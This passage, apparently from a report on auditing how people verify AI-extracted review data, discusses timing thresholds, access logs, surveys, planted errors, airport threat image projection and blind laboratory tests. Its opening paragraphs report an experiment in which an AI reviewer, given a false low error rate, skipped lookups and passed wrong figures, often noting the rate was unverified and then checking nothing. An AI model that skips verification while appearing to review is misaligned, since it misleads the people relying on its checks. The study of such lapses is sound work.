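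In another experiment, the reviewer decided how much to check. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates, as the theory predicts. But 96% of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine, so it didn't adjust gradually as in the table above. Lijo then gave it 40 briefs from a set with a 30% error rate and told it that the rate was 3%. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. Telling it to treat the claimed rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

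In these last tests, the reviewer let a wrong figure through 16 times, each time without having opened a line that would have exposed the error. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did open such a line. A log of lookups would therefore have been an excellent measure of whether this reviewer checked. The experiment shows nothing directly about people, as Lijo says, and there is good evidence that people can open the right line and still miss the error.

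### Checks that are too fast

A short time is more informative than a long one, because nobody can check a number against a paper in one second. Educational testers have used response times this way since at least 2005, when Wise and Kong separated rapid guesses on computer-based tests from real attempts by setting a time threshold for each question. The share of questions on which a test-taker exceeds the threshold is a measure of effort. Wise (2017) argues in *Rapid‐guessing behavior* that very short response times indicate disengagement on both high-stakes and low-stakes tests.

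The timing of rapid responses can also help explain them. In important exams they often come from people running out of time, while in tests that don't matter to the test-taker they tend to be scattered throughout. A verifier whose fast approvals all come on the last afternoon before a deadline probably needs more time. If the fast approvals are spread over the whole review, the verifier may have decided that checking is pointless.

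The simplest threshold is the same for every item, but some items take longer than others. Testers therefore also look at the distribution of times for each question. If there is one cluster of very fast responses and another of slower ones, they set the threshold between the two. A review team could do this for each field on its form. It could also time a colleague who knows exactly where the number is and goes to it as fast as possible, since anyone quicker than that can't have looked in the paper.

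Total time similarly limits how many fields a verifier can have checked across a whole review. If the fastest real check takes 30 seconds and a verifier spent three hours on 800 fields, they checked at most 360 of them, or 45%. They may still have caught more than 45% of the errors if they chose the fields most likely to be wrong, and they may have spotted an impossible value, such as a mean age of 430, without opening the source.

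The threshold can also flag careful people. A verifier might read and remember a whole results table, then confirm ten fields in ten seconds. The clinician who spent about 20 seconds on each of Li and colleagues' risk-of-bias judgments had already found the relevant passages. Adding up the time for each paper or table is safer than judging single fields. If the platform shows the supporting passage beside the value, a real check may take only a few seconds, so the threshold will rule out much less.

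A long time per item is weak evidence of careful checking. The recorded time can include interruptions, such as answering an email, and the teams in Gartlehner and colleagues' study had trouble tracking their time consistently even though they were trying to. A slow verifier can still accept a number from the wrong part of the paper.

### Looking without seeing

A log of opened sources avoids some of these problems because it records whether the verifier opened the evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that shows the limits of such a log. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, most of the students got a diagnosis from an automated aid and were supposed to confirm it before ordering a repair. The tank levels,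 flow rates and other readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened.

Before ordering a repair, the students opened on average more than 90% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of them followed it. Of the 18 who did, only seven had skipped some of the necessary readings, while the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

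Manzey and colleagues doubt that those 11 misunderstood the readings, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the fault spent much longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent about the same time as usual, as though they had clicked through the procedure without taking anything in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after each student's decision on a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had opened and what it showed. The results suggested three reasons why people follow wrong advice: they skip some of the evidence, they look at it without taking it in, or they see the contradiction and trust the aid anyway.

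Each of these seems to be more common in some studies than in others. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the necessary readings. An access log would have shown most of those failures, but not 11 of the 18 failures in the 2012 experiment.

If verifiers can read the paper only on the extraction platform, a log that shows no visit to the paper is strong evidence that nobody checked the value against it. If they read PDFs in another program or work from printouts, people who checked properly will look as if they didn't. A logged visit is weaker evidence that someone checked, and it is weakest for fields wrongly marked "not reported", because opening one page doesn't show that the verifier searched the rest of the paper.

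The researchers' follow-up questions may be worth copying. After a verifier confirms a field, the platform could occasionally hide the value and ask what the paper reported and for which group of patients. Someone who has just checked the field should be able to answer. However, the questions would interrupt the work, and a verifier who expects them will probably read more carefully than usual.

### What people say about their checking

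The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people how much they do. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to draft clinical documents. On average, these 56 said they verified 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record (95% interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less. Those who had come across an error serious enough to affect a patient reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others.

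If we took the 70% literally and assumed that people notice 80% of the errors in the outputs they check, they would catch 56% of errors overall. They would catch more if they skipped the outputs least likely to be wrong, which they may be doing. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish this selective review from complacency. No one compared the answers with what people actually did, and clinicians are probably reluctant to admit that they sign letters they haven't read.

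The wording of the question matters too. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes. They report that 41% corrected nearly all the scribe's notes and 16% corrected 10% or fewer, yet 44% said they found errors in only 10% to 30% of notes. Either many of the corrections were matters of style, as at Davis, or some doctors were saying how often they corrected an error once they had found one. The paper describes the answers both ways.

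People are unreliable judges even of their own speed. Lijo cites a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on their work when they could use AI. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought AI made them faster. A verifier's estimate of their own checking time could easily be as far off.

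Surveys can still help a team understand how its verifiers work. A verifier may say that they always check the outcome data but take study characteristics on trust, and the team can then decide whether that is acceptable.

### Calibrating these measures with planted errors

To catch an error, a verifier has to look at the evidence and notice that it contradicts the extracted value. Times, access logs and surveys mostly measure whether verifiers look. Testing whether they notice requires a wrong value whose correct answer is known. Adding a small seeded sample can therefore make these records more informative than they are alone.

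Suppose that the platform in the imaginary review logs whether the verifier opened the paper while working on each field. For the 97 valid seeds, the results might be:

| What the log shows | Seeds | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier opened the paper | 77 | 71 | 92% |
| Verifier did not open the paper | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The verifiers opened the paper for 79% of the seeds and caught 76% of all seeds. If the log for the next review shows that they opened it for only half of the fields, the team can expect a detection rate of about 54%. This forecast is rough because it relies on a small sample. The verifiers caught 3 of the 20 seeds for which they didn't open the paper, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 36%. The forecast also assumes that people who open the paper read it as carefully as before. The life-support experiment is a reason to retest that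 assumption occasionally with new seeds.

Calibrating time is harder. Estimating κ by comparing the times for caught and missed seeds can be misleading, because a verifier who notices a wrong number stops, rereads the table and types in a correction, as the students in the capsule did when a reading looked wrong. The caught seeds will therefore have longer times even if spending longer doesn't help people catch errors. Lijo avoided this by deciding in advance how many lookups the reviewer could make. A team could similarly ask its verifiers to spend 30 seconds per field on some randomly chosen papers and two minutes on others. It could also use each verifier's typical pace on correct fields, which finding an error doesn't affect.

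One value of κ won't cover every type of error. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures that came from another company's accounts, probably because the same number appeared twice in the brief. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. A team whose seeds are mostly easy to catch would conclude that its verifiers need very little time.

The edit rate benefits most from calibration. Seeds supply *s*, and the auditor's count of false alarms supplies *f*. The identity then gives the model's error rate:

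*q* = (edit rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With an edit rate of 4%, a detection rate of 80% and no false alarms, the model was wrong in 5% of fields, which is the same 120 errors that Mills's formula gave. If the edits included changes to 0.5% of the correct values, the estimated error rate would drop to 4.4%.

Suppose that the edit rate falls to 2% in the next review. Either the model's error rate has halved to 2.5% or the verifiers' detection rate has halved to 40%. The team can tell which by planting 25 new seeds. The verifiers should catch about 20 of them if their detection rate is still 80%, and about 10 if it has fallen to 40%. If the team puts the dividing line at 15, it will choose the wrong explanation less than 4% of the time. Twenty-five seeds are enough because the two rates are far apart.

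These calibrations stop being valid when the model, the platform or the people change, and they can also stop being valid when people learn what the team is counting. Verifiers who know that the team logs opened papers can open them all without reading them, and those who know about a ten-second threshold can wait slightly longer than that on every item.

Any flaw in the seeds also distorts the estimate of the model's error rate. If verifiers catch 80% of the seeds but only 60% of the real errors, the team will estimate a rate of 5% when it is really 6.7%.

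## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones

Seeded errors can calibrate an edit rate or an access log only if verifiers catch them about as often as they catch the model's own mistakes. The auditor in the imaginary review had only eight known real errors, far too few to test this. Nobody appears to have run a larger test on extracted data, but there is one from airport security. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared how often screeners at a European airport caught planted images of weapons with how often they caught real weapons that testers carried to the checkpoint.

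### How airports plant weapons

A threat image projection system holds a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. The software merges one of these images into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, at a random position, for about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the planted image. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag. The screener's detection rate is the share of planted images they catch.

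Airports use this rate to judge screeners. In the European Union, a screener who falls below a set level has to do extra training. Airports also want screeners to see threats more often, because real bombs almost never turn up and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote about radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

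### Planted weapons and real ones

Buser and colleagues had records of 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw in cabin baggage between July 2015 and June 2019. The same airport regularly ran covert tests, in which it sent people through security with a real prohibited item. The researchers used 1,184 of these tests, all with the item in a bag, and compared each result with the screener's detection rate for planted images in the half-year before and after it. (The paper's counts of tests and screeners differ slightly from place to place.)

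Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-image score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests overall, so a screener one standard deviation above average would pass about 85%, and one standard deviation below, about 72%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.25 to 1.7, so the link is unlikely to be chance. But the scores included planted images that screeners saw after the covert test, so this is a weaker kind of prediction than one based only on earlier scores.

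The absolute detection rates differed. The average rate for planted images rose during the four years and passed 90% in the last year and a half, while the average for real items was 79%. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats.

The difficulty of the real item also mattered much more than who was looking. The airport's quality team rated how complex each covert test was, and the statistical model adjusted for that rating. Its coefficients imply these pass rates for a gun in a bag at one of the airport's checkpoints:

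| Complexity of the covert test | Screener one standard deviation below average on planted images | Average screener | Screener one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Level 2 | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| Level 3 | 27% | 35% | 44% |

Going from level 1 to level 3 lowers the odds of detection as much as a drop of more than five standard deviations in the screener's score. An average screener could therefore catch 82% or 35% of real weapons, depending on the level. The model also implies that, at level 1, an average screener catches 83% of bombs but only 69% of knives.

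Part of the link may reflect how readily screeners stop bags, since a screener who stops every slightly odd bag will catch more planted weapons and more real ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't check this because the system recorded only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. At the airport that Hofer and Schwaninger studied in 2005, individual screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of bags without a planted item. An extraction auditor can tell false alarms from real errors by checking the verifiers' flags against the paper.

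### How many planted images make a score reliable

Before a score can predict anything about a person, it has to be reasonably stable. Psychologists treat an observed score, *X*, as the sum of the person's true score, *T*, and a random error, *e*. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *e*)

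At a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Textbooks suggest at least 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first indication, and at least 0.8, ideally 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job.

To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues split each screener's planted images into two halves at random, calculated a detection rate for each half, and measured the correlation between the two across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. This gives the reliability of a test half as long as the real one. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, converts it. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

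*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

In the first half-year, for example, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. Twice as many would give 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. The formula closely matched the reliabilities that the researchers measured directly for tests of up to 100 images, even though it is designed for questionnaires, where everybody answers the same questions, and every screener saw different weapons in different bags.

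| Reliability wanted | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

By the eighth half-year, more than half of the screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.7, and nobody had seen enough for 0.9.

Reliability fell because scores bunched together as they approached 100%, and the real differences between screeners shrank faster than random error did. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. They couldn't tell whether the average had risen because screeners had become better at the job or because they had become familiar with the image library. The airport replaced only around a tenth of its images each year, so familiarity is a possible explanation.

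Planted errors work the same way. The variance of the random error in a verifier's detection rate is the square of the standard error given earlier, *p*(1 − *p*)/*S*. If verifiers average 76% and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, each verifier needs about 43 seeds for a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, each needs about 170. With the roughly 33 seeds each verifier got in the imaginary review, the reliability would be about 0.65 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

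An audit with low reliability can still measure a team's overall detection rate. If three verifiers all had a true detection rate of exactly 76%, the reliability of their scores would be zero because their true rates wouldn't differ, but 100 seeds would still measure the team's rate to within about 9 points. Reliability matters when a team wants to compare verifiers.

The airport data also help estimate the correlation between two seeds checked by the same person, which an auditor has to guess at the start. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the airport figures gives a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.02 between two planted images seen by the same screener, compared with the 0.1 tried earlier. At 0.02, 100 seeds spread over three verifiers give about as much information as 60 independent seeds, compared with 24 at 0.1. I expect the correlation for extraction to fall between the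 airport value and 0.1, because airports select, train and certify their screeners, while a review team uses whoever is available.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two decades ago, Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners' scores were much less reliable for cabin baggage than for checked baggage. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners over seven months, the correlation between scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months.

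The cabin screeners caught almost every planted image, so their scores hardly differed. The images for checked baggage were harder and more uniform. They were more uniform because those screeners worked away from the passengers and the system could show them complete pre-recorded bags. Police experts had chosen 64 bombs, and each appeared in eight bags of graded difficulty. In cabin baggage, the software added the image of a weapon to whatever bag came along, so a screener might by chance get a gun in a nearly empty bag or one under a tangle of cables.

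A review team can copy the checked-baggage design by having all three verifiers check the same ten seeded papers. Nobody gets an easier set, so differences between the verifiers are less likely to come from which papers they were given. The drawback is that two of the three checks on each paper are extra work.

Evidence on whether scores predict the detection of real items was also mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) found that a 72-image tablet game could predict how well American screeners did at work. (Two of the three co-own a company that assesses aviation security performance, according to their 2017 poster on the same work.) The study also had planted-image scores and covert-test results, and Buser and colleagues report that these had a correlation of 0.31 in one of its data sets and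 none in the other.

Two noisy scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure exactly the same ability, so a correlation of zero may not mean that they measure different abilities. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the Buser data, each screener had about 2.5 covert tests. If one covert test reveals as little about a screener as one planted image, a score from 2.5 of them has a reliability of about 0.05. Its expected correlation with a planted-image score of reliability 0.85 is then at most about 0.2, which a small data set could easily miss. Buser and colleagues found the link because they had over a thousand covert tests and modelled each one separately.

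### Planted images that look wrong

Planted images can be easier to spot than real threats because they look odd. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained an artefact, nearly always a weapon that seemed to pass through another object or lay at an implausible angle. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems, which is the "third" that Buser and colleagues cite.

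Of the images where the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, 65% had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of those where it had placed the weapon in a bag. Images also looked more natural when other objects partly covered the weapon and the bag was cluttered.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted images. Even if they caught every one of the unrealistic 34%, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, so odd-looking images would have inflated the score by only six points. But this estimate accounts only for flaws that screeners could notice and name. They rarely see real bombs, so they may not know when a planted one has the wrong colour, and Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that an artefact could affect detection without anyone being aware of it.

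One study concludes that planted images probably overstate how often screeners catch real threats but are still suitable for comparing screeners. It cites an earlier finding that people who score better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

In extracted data, a wrong sample size for a trial that states the number in its title is the equivalent of a gun on a purse. The tray result suggests checking where the errors were planted as well as how they look. A planted number is probably hardest to spot in a crowded results table, which is also where the model tends to make mistakes. The next section covers whether verifiers learn to recognise planted errors.

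### Rare errors are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in simulated baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look for as long as they liked, as a verifier can, so limited viewing time doesn't explain the misses. Other researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

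Part of the effect comes from a higher threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review, describes how people who rarely see a target become more reluctant to report one, so they catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide faster that no target is there, and eye-tracking shows that they look at fewer of the objects in each image.

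The best test of the effect in a real workplace is also a kind of seeded audit. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Fifty were normal, and fifty showed cancers that biopsies had confirmed or that were visible in hindsight. They gave the cases invented names and numbers and added them slowly, over nine months, so that cancers made up about 1% of cases instead of the usual 0.3%. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported having recognised one before then.

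In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers and everyone knew it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

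Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. But they argue that motivation can't easily explain why the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, since they should have been more motivated when they thought they were reading real patients' scans. They also suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

Radiologists from one practice caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic and 88% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The clinic rate comes from all 14 radiologists and the laboratory rate from only six of them, but the pattern held when Evans and colleagues counted only those six radiologists' clinic readings. An extraction audit that fills a dataset with errors measures something closer to the laboratory rate. If the model is wrong in 1% of fields, planting 24 seeds instead of 100 would raise the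 share of wrong fields to only 2%, but it would take four reviews to collect about a hundred results. Evans and colleagues made the same trade, taking nine months over 100 cases.

Switching from detection rates to the sensitivity measure *d′* may not remove the problem, because the usual formula assumes that impressions of wrong items are as varied as impressions of right ones. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites several studies in which screeners' impressions of safe bags had about 0.6 times the spread of their impressions of dangerous ones. At that ratio, a screener who catches 70% of threats with 5% false alarms, and then becomes less willing to flag bags, would catch about 55% with 1% false alarms. Their *d′* would rise from 2.17 to 2.44, although they are no better at spotting weapons and miss more of them. Impressions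 of planted extraction errors probably also vary more than impressions of correct data, because the errors range from obvious to nearly invisible.

People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so planting errors might also improve the checking itself, which is part of why airports do it. There is little laboratory evidence for this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. That method gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Adding a common target to help people find a rare one didn't work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases into a simulated screening task was no better than having two people read each scan,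 and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the effect as stubborn.

The most relevant result for extraction is that adding a common target did not help people find other targets. If the same is true of extraction, planting many swapped treatment arms will make verifiers better at finding swapped arms but do little to help them catch a standard error entered as a standard deviation. The audit would then overstate how well they catch swapped arms in ordinary work.

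### What carries over to extracted data

Comparing scores on planted errors is a better guide to how well people catch real errors than any single score is. If a team plants the same kinds of errors before and after it changes platform, it can reasonably take a clear drop in the score as a sign that checking has got worse. At the airport, better scores on planted images were associated with better results on real items, even though the detection rates for the two differed.

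Comparing catch rates before and after a change only works if the seeds are hard enough. Suppose a change of platform halves the odds that a verifier catches any error. Verifiers who used to catch 75% of real errors would now catch 60%, but if the seeds are very easy, their catch rate on seeds might fall only from 98% to 96%. The team would need about 1,140 seeds before the change and as many after it to detect that two-point drop reliably. With far fewer, it would probably conclude that nothing had happened. If the seeds were as hard as the real errors, about 150 each time would be enough.

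A catch rate that rises over several years may not mean that checking has improved. At the airport, nobody could say whether screeners had got better or had learned to recognise the items in the library. Verifiers of extracted data can't memorise particular seeds, because each review brings new papers, but they can learn the auditor's habits, such as putting baseline numbers in follow-up fields. An auditor can better tell improvement from familiarity by keeping a written recipe for each type of error and having someone rate the difficulty of the seeds each time, as the airport did for its covert tests.

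The absolute detection rate is the least reliable number. Airport scores were too high, and restricting seeds to fields with a clear answer also inflates the rate. But the auditor also leaves out obvious errors, such as a mean age of 430, which the model may sometimes make and any verifier would catch. The seeds in extraction could therefore be harder to catch than the real errors, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Until someone measures this, the 76% detection rate in the imaginary review is best read as the rate for those seeds. Using it to estimate the errors left in the data is even less reliable.

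A catch rate also applies only to the types of error the team planted. In the covert tests, detection rates for bombs and knives differed by 14 points for the same screener at the same level of complexity. A wrongly blank field differs from a swapped arm at least as much as a knife differs from a bomb, so a team that planted no blanks has not tested whether its verifiers look for missing data.

Review teams could settle much of this more easily than airports can. Real bombs are so rare that airports have to send in fake smugglers, but a language model makes dozens of real errors. At the 6% error rate in the imaginary review, extracting 40 of the 60 trials by hand would reveal about 100 of them. If the same papers also contained 100 seeded errors, a team could probably detect a 20-point difference between the detection rates for real and seeded errors. Extracting that many trials by hand is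 most of the work the model was supposed to save, so a one-off study by a software vendor or a group of review teams makes more sense than each team running its own.

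## How checkers behave once they know errors are planted

Before the verifiers in the imaginary review open the dataset, the auditor has to decide what to tell them. If she says nothing, they check as they always do. If she tells them the dataset contains planted errors but not where they are, they know any field might be a test. Some verifiers may also learn to recognise individual seeds, because a value looks odd or a colleague has pointed it out, and the detection rate is then a poor measure of how they check ordinary data.

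A fully secret audit works about once per person, because the auditor shows the verifiers their own seeds at the end. All three then know that the team runs audits, and they will remember it during the next review.

Checkers who know that errors are planted might check more carefully, or they might hunt for the planted errors and neglect everything else. They might also relax once they have found one, share the answers, or resent the test. Nobody appears to have measured any of these reactions in people who check a language model's output. In the most similar experiments, students used an automated aid that sometimes failed. The other evidence comes from laboratories, airports, online piecework and office email.

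### Warnings and first-hand failures

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is easier than having them experience one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures, using an earlier version of the simulated space capsule described in the section on edit rates. They warned all 24 engineering students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults for half the students, while for the other half it gave no alarm for two of the ten.

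The students then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid first failed to raise an alarm at the tenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid failed again three faults later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group missed the fault. The warned group had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference at the first failure is too large to be due to chance.

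At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, with little difference between the groups. Practice with silent failures had made students look around more while the aid was quiet, but it hadn't made them check its diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which students met wrong diagnoses in practice. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look around more when no alarm was showing.

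In data extraction, a field that the model wrongly marks "not reported" is like an alarm that never sounds, and a wrong number is like a wrong diagnosis. If verifiers behave like the students, an audit that plants only wrong numbers will teach them to compare numbers with the paper, but not to check fields marked "not reported". The imaginary audit plants both kinds of error because its error log contained both.

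The benefit of an early wrong diagnosis lasted for at least a working session. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 students got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave a final wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had got the early wrong diagnosis accepted the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

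In that experiment, students who started with a wrong diagnosis from the aid said they trusted it less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But throughout the two-hour session they opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other group. So a verifier who says they trust the model again may still be checking it.

Nobody followed the students beyond that day, but a team may spend weeks verifying a review. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both problems, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in experts or novices. This is compatible with the students' results if exposure to failures only reduces the bias, as the two students who still accepted the wrong diagnosis suggest.

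Every student in these studies had heard that the aid could fail, so the experiments can't show how a warning compares with no warning. They do show that most people can be unprepared for the first failure even after a warning. An email announcing planted errors may affect verifiers less than finding their first error does.

### Why an announcement might raise the score

Verifiers who are told that someone has planted errors have more reason to check carefully, because more of the fields are wrong and a colleague will count the errors they miss.

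Lijo's search formula, which weighs checking time against the time lost to missed errors, gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose again that finding an error takes one minute on average and that missing one loses 100 minutes later. With the model's own error rate of 6.25%, the best checking time is 1.8 minutes per field, and verifiers find 84% of the errors. The seeds raise the share of wrong fields to about 10.9%. If verifiers mind missing a planted error as much as a real one, they should spend 2.4 minutes per field and will find 91% of the errors.

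Telling the verifiers that errors are planted would then add seven percentage points to the detection rate. They would also catch about ten more of the model's own errors, which would save 17 hours of later corrections, but the extra checking would take 22 hours.

A verifier who cared only about the finished dataset would ignore the seeds, because the auditor will remove them anyway. How much knowing about the seeds changes people's checking therefore depends on how much they mind being caught missing one. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted weapons, which gives them a strong reason to mind. A small academic team has no such system, so its verifiers might hardly react.

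A group of review teams could measure how knowing that errors are planted affects verifiers by telling half of them, chosen at random. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 86% in the share of seeded errors caught, they would need about 240 seeds in each half, and more if seeds given to the same person tend to be caught or missed together.

### Declared and blind tests in laboratories

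Laboratories have long experience of being tested openly. To keep its accreditation, a laboratory regularly receives samples whose contents the organiser already knows, and it reports what it finds. The staff know which samples these are in a declared test, but in a blind test the samples look like ordinary work.

In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control tested 13 laboratories that analysed urine for methadone clinics (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985, *Crisis in Drug Testing*). The researchers sent in samples under the names of supposed patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates and from 0% to 100% on samples containing cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones.

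Those laboratories used methods that are now 40 years old, and verifiers who know only that seeds exist have less information than a technician holding a labelled test sample. The result is therefore better evidence about seeds that verifiers can recognise than about seeds they cannot. Someone who knows that a particular field is a test will check it properly, so the score will show their best performance.

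The Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's crime laboratory, has run blind tests for years without its staff spotting most of them. Its quality division makes up cases and submits them as if they were real. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases belong to it, just as a verifier may know that errors have been seeded but not where. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) report that the centre submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, or about 6%.

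An analyst who guessed correctly and kept quiet may be missing from that count. Still, a recognition rate near 6% would do little harm to a seeded-error audit. If verifiers recognise a share *g* of the seeds and catch all of those, and catch a share *d* of the rest, the audit will report

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *d*

If checkers recognise 6% of the seeds as planted (*g*) and catch 76% of the rest (*d*), the reported detection rate is 77%. If they recognised 30% of the seeds, the reported rate would be 83%, and the team would overestimate how well it checks.

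Houston's quality staff have an advantage over the auditor because they can make up a whole case and send it through the normal channels. The auditor has to alter a few fields in a real paper's record, among dozens that she leaves unchanged.

### How people recognise a seed

Airport screeners sometimes recognise planted weapons because they look artificial, according to work by Bassetti that Buser and colleagues cite. The screeners' ratings described earlier suggest that the two main flaws are weapons lying at odd angles and weapons that seem to pass through other objects, such as a bomb through the heel of a shoe.

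In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, who had collected those ratings, measured whether these flaws help people find the weapon. They had 83 screeners search images from their airport's own system. Misaligned weapons were easier to find, and the researchers estimated that screeners would miss such an image 6.5 percentage points more often if the weapon were properly aligned. Implausibly placed weapons were no easier to find than others.

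The researchers think the difference comes from when a screener notices each flaw. A screener can notice an object at an odd angle before knowing what it is, but must already have found a bomb to see that it passes through a shoe.

Errors planted in extracted data can be flawed in two ways. A verifier can notice an odd number of decimal places before reading anything, which makes the error easier to catch. A supporting quotation that doesn't match the planted value is noticeable only when the verifier reads it, as a careful verifier would anyway. Auditors with limited time should therefore fix the formatting first.

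Misaligned weapons appeared in about one in six images, so removing the flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that screeners who looked only for misaligned objects would catch about a sixth of planted weapons, far fewer than the airport's screeners caught. They conclude that screeners mostly search for weapons and don't hunt for flaws. Their argument rules out screeners who look only for flaws, but screeners could search normally and also give oddly placed objects a second look. Easy bags distorted the results more, since the detection rate fell by about 10 points when the researchers left out the least cluttered images.

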